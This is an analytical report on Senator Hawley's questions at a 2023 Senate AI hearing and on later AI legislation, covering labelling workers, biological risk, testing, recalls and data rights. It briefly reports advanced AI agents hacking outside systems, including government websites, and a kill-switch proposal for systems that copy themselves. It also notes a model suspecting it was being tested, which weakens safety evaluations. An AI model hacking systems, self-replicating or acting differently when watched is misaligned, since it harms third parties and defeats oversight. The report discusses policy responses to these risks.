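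LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows that the bill had no co-sponsor or amendments and that the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. Hawley sits on that committee, and his party has the majority. PolicyRisk's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* still listed the bill as introduced at the end of August 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

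### The Kenyan workers

Hawley spent the rest of his second turn on a Wall Street Journal article, "Cleaning Up ChatGPT Takes Heavy Toll on Human Workers", which he put into the hearing record. Workers for a contractor in Kenya had read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such text. Some said the work had traumatised them.

Hawley twice read out the workers' average pay, which was between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. He said OpenAI had thought they were earning more than $12. A client can make this mistake if it looks at the hourly rate it pays a contractor and never checks how much reaches the worker. The lowest average is about an eighth of $12, and the highest is less than a third. Hawley considered it worse than a mistake and called it a "classic corporate outsource maneuver", in which a company sends harmful work abroad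 and then claims to know nothing about the conditions.

Hawley also spoke of "a thousand or more workers". TIME had reported in January 2023 that the Kenyan labelling team had about three dozen, so his figure probably included other labelling contractors.

Hawley asked how widespread this was in the industry. Amodei said he couldn't speak for other companies but gave two reasons why Anthropic was different. The first was constitutional AI, which he said "substantially reduces" the need for such labour but does not eliminate it.

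Anthropic's 2022 research supports him on this. In that version of the method, a model took over judging which answers were less harmful, the part of the work closest to what the Kenyans did. But people still compared answers for helpfulness and wrote many of the provocative questions used in training. Anthropic's use of AI feedback also did nothing for people who labelled data for other companies.

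In his second answer, Amodei said that "something like northwards of 75 percent" of the workers at Anthropic's contractors were in the United States and Canada, and that all of them earned more than California's minimum wage, then $15.50 an hour. He said he would have to talk to Hawley directly for exact numbers. His claim is plausible, but he made it from memory, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record lists no such figures among its additional material, only the newspaper article.

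Workers can earn a good hourly rate and still have bad conditions. In May 2025, workers in California sued Surge AI, a labelling company whose clients have included Anthropic, claiming that it had misclassified them as independent contractors and not paid them for some of their time. This was an allegation against a supplier, and it doesn't show that Amodei was wrong in 2023. But a senator who wanted to "hold" Anthropic to its answer, as Hawley said he did, would need to ask about paid hours and employment status as well as rates.

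### Two complaints about the same work

Hawley combined two complaints, that companies mistreat foreign workers and that Americans should have had the jobs. He asked what was wrong with "having a technology that actually employs people" in the United States "and pays them well." Blumenthal agreed but said that American workers would first need training.

A company could deal with the mistreatment while keeping the jobs in Kenya, by paying workers properly, limiting their exposure to disturbing material and providing psychological care. Moving the work to Missouri would resolve the complaint about foreign labour, but the Kenyan workers would lose their pay.

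American labour law would have raised the Kenyan workers' wages, but moving the work to the United States wouldn't have made it harmless, because someone would still have had to read the same text. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American content moderators who said that reviewing violent and abusive posts had damaged their mental health.

Amodei's first answer addresses the complaint about mistreatment much better than the one about jobs. Having a model do the labelling spares workers from reading descriptions of abuse, but it doesn't create labelling jobs in Missouri. Hawley praised him for "charting a different course" without mentioning the lack of jobs.

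Hawley said at the hearing that Congress needed to find out what the companies' labour practices were, and that it should expect companies with access to American markets to employ Americans. He did not propose a specific labour law. In November 2025 he and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced a bill that would require large companies to tell the Labor Department about layoffs caused by AI. The bill addressed his concern for American jobs, but not the treatment of contractors' workers abroad.

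## Catastrophic risk, personal data and what Congress should do

Hawley asked no questions about extinction or people losing control of AI, but Blumenthal raised both. Blumenthal mentioned extinction in his opening statement and later asked whether people could build defences against a superhuman AI that might, on its own, create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply. Hawley heard from the witnesses about catastrophic risk (the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as a biological attack or loss of human control over AI). In his last turn, he asked each witness for one or at most two things that Congress "ought to do right now", which gave them a chance to return to the subject.

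Bartz's Reuters report, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, put the biological danger first, which might have led readers to think that the two senators shared the same main fear. Hawley's only words in it are his call for safeguards to make AI good for the American people, which came from a passage about corporate profits. The next day's press release from Hawley's office kept to the subjects of his first two turns and mentioned neither biological weapons nor extinction.

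### What the witnesses asked for

Russell wanted a federal agency for AI. He expected AI to eventually produce most of the country's economic output, and thought an industry that large needed an overall regulator. He also wanted the government to force systems off the market if they broke certain rules, for example by defaming real people or helping terrorists build biological weapons. He proposed a kill switch that would have to be activated if a system broke into other computers or copied itself.

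He wanted to change how companies spend their money because he thought no government agency could match their spending. Under his plan, a company could not sell a recalled system again until it showed that the system would never repeat the fault. That could bankrupt the company, so it would have a strong reason to understand its systems before selling them.

Bengio agreed with Russell and added that the country should spend as much on safety as on making AI more capable, through incentives for companies and direct funding for nonprofits. In his written testimony, Bengio compared the effort to the space programme. Part of the money would pay for defences against rogue AI, because he expected some people to ignore any rules. He wanted several allied countries to do this work, in case one of them stopped being a democracy.

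Amodei asked for a testing and auditing regime that would require new models to pass safety tests, some run by outsiders, before release. Regulators could start with one danger and add tests for others later. He argued that nobody can easily tell whether a model is dangerous by talking to it, so without tests the government would be "shooting in the dark". He didn't mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as it happened quickly.

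Hawley thanked all three but did not ask any of them to defend their answers.

### How the proposals would handle a dangerous model

If a company unknowingly trains a model that could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon, only Amodei's tests are meant to catch this before release, and they work only if the testers look for the right things. Amodei told the senators that the science of testing was "in its infancy" and that companies could not easily find every bad behaviour without first releasing a model widely. He expected that at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, a model would pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe.

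The quality of the testers matters too. Anthropic had worked with leading biosecurity experts, but Blumenthal recalled hearing of another company that used graduate students for the same job. If both companies reported finding nothing, the second company's report would be much weaker evidence that its model was safe.

Russell's recalls are meant for faulty models that get past the tests, and Amodei supported recalls for that reason. But a model can't be recalled until someone notices the fault, which might happen only after an attack. In his written testimony, Bengio made a point that is a good reason not to rely on recalls. He observed that people tend to fix loopholes only after someone has exploited them, and warned that with superhuman AI there may be only a few chances to get it right.

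Recalls also fail when anyone can download the model. Amodei pointed out that a company can change a model on its own servers or cut off a user, but loses that power once it releases the model openly.

Russell's rule on defamation would have been hard to enforce. All the chatbots of 2023 sometimes invented false claims about real people, and no company could have promised that its chatbot would stop. Russell said this was no excuse. A regulator would probably have stopped enforcing the rule rather than shut down the whole industry.

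The spending Bengio proposed might have paid for better tests, which would have made Amodei's proposal much stronger, but it would not have stopped the release. Matching the start-up funding Russell described would have cost about $120 billion a year. Companies and regulators would also have argued about what counts as safety spending. A company could claim the cost of training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, because that training makes the chatbot safer as well as a better product.

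Testing looks like the best single answer to the biological danger, but Russell's list was closer to what went wrong in 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes several cases, disclosed by AI companies, in which their most advanced models hacked into outside systems, including government websites. Russell had named breaking into other computers as a reason to switch a system off. A compulsory kill switch could work on a model that a lab uses only internally, which a market recall would not affect.

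### How Amodei's biological forecast turned out

Amodei warned that AI tools could already, in July 2023, supply some of the specialised knowledge needed to make biological weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a "substantial risk" that they would supply the rest within two to three years. He told Hawley that Congress should aim for 2025 or 2026, and thought there was some chance that the danger would arrive in 2024.

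Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their safeguards within two years of the hearing. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, also without firm evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. These decisions fit the timing of Amodei's prediction, but neither company had confirmed the danger he described.

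Independent researchers have found evidence on both sides. In April 2025, a team that included the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio published a test of practical virology questions. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

Answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work, though. That summer the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. About 5% of those who could use AI models completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those who had only the internet. Chance could easily explain that difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to be sure that AI had helped.

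So Amodei was roughly right about how quickly models would acquire expert knowledge. He had called expertise "one of the things" that keep people safe, and the trial suggests that practical skill is another. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable, so its result may be out of date.

Models may also behave differently when researchers test them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. If a model acts more cautiously when it detects a test, a good result may be weak evidence of how it will act in ordinary use.

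No large AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known. This doesn't refute Amodei, because he was warning about what would happen without restraints, and the leading companies had added some by 2025.

Those restraints came from the companies, since Congress missed his deadline. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

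Anthropic's position may have softened. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. If Hashim is right, Anthropic was asking Congress for much less than Amodei had requested under oath in 2023.

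### Should Americans own their data?

Hawley's last question was about the personal information that companies use to train AI, such as credit histories and social media posts. He asked whether Congress should give every American a property right in their data and make AI companies pay to use it.

Only Bengio replied. He said it isn't always possible to trace an output to a particular piece of data, because models combine information from many sources. He supported payment where an output is close enough to a copyrighted work. He thought there would have to be some other way to share the money with other people who lose out, such as artists.

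Bengio was right about outputs, but Hawley had asked about what goes into a model. A company can keep a list of its training data without knowing which item influenced a particular sentence, and it could pay for each item on the list. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. (The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, so the authors were being paid for the piracy.)

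If companies divided the same $1.5 billion among all Americans under such a scheme, each person would receive less than $5. For someone whose credit history is in a training set, the right to refuse would matter much more than the payment, and Hawley raised consent first in his question.

Amodei did not answer, although the question clearly concerned Anthropic. The company trained on public internet text, despite his earlier remark. According to DailyAI, the training data for Claude 2 also included licensed data sets and data from users.

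Anthropic said in an archived policy that it did not set out to collect personal data, but that its training data might include some because so much of the internet is about people. That would have been a better reply. A property right would presumably cover this data too, and Anthropic would have trouble finding and asking all the owners.

In July 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue for compensation if a company used their data or work without their express consent. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and has not become law.

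### Hawley's changing view of an AI agency

Bengio and Russell told the senators that the country needed a new agency. Bengio argued that Congress could not predict which rules it would need in one, two or three years, so somebody had to be able to update them.

Hawley told Altman in May 2023 that he distrusted agencies, but in September he and Blumenthal published a framework for AI legislation that included an independent oversight body. The body would license companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The framework also called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, which partly addresses Hawley's worry about industry capture. The July hearing can't fully explain his change of mind, because licensing was already among his principles in June. The two senators never introduced the framework as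 a single bill.

Hawley's next proposal, introduced with Blumenthal in September 2025, was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced AI would have to give the department information about their systems before deploying them, according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that participation would be compulsory for any developer whose systems exceed a set amount of computing power.

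This is close to what Amodei requested, except that he wanted models to have to pass their tests. The bill only requires developers to take part in the programme and hand over what the department asks for, so a company that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly on the tests.

The programme would assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents". Roll Call reports that these could include loss of control, foreign adversaries turning a system into a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. Hawley's bill covers big companies and American jobs, which he asked about in 2023, and loss of control, which he left to Blumenthal at the time.

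The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz, who blocked Hawley's Section 230 bill in 2023, now chairs that committee.

In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders to hold a vote on the bill. They wrote that hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election, and President Trump had just called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. The bill has not become law.

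### Back to lawsuits

Hawley also kept working on liability. On the day he introduced the risk evaluation bill, he joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in introducing the AI LEAD Act. It would create a federal right to bring product liability claims when an AI system causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Hawley's June 2023 bill did not contain such a right. wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* lists no action on the act after its referral to the Judiciary Committee.

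On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a hearing on AI agents that hack into other systems. He called the agents "a product" and argued that companies that make them recklessly should be responsible for the damage. The next day, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking.

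Recklessness may be hard to prove when an agent does something that surprises the people who built it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's hearing that some criminal laws might similarly be of limited use because they require proof of intent. He recommended strict liability for developers, under which victims would not have to prove the company was at fault.

Hawley has had more success with a bill about children. In April 2026 the Judiciary Committee unanimously approved his GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they aren't human, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

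Members of Congress other than Hawley now lead the strongest proposals on testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills combine an agency, as Russell proposed, with tests similar to those Amodei proposed. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest, would let the government issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

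The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Hawley's bills on data, product liability and risk evaluation will lapse a few days later, when this Congress ends, unless it passes them.
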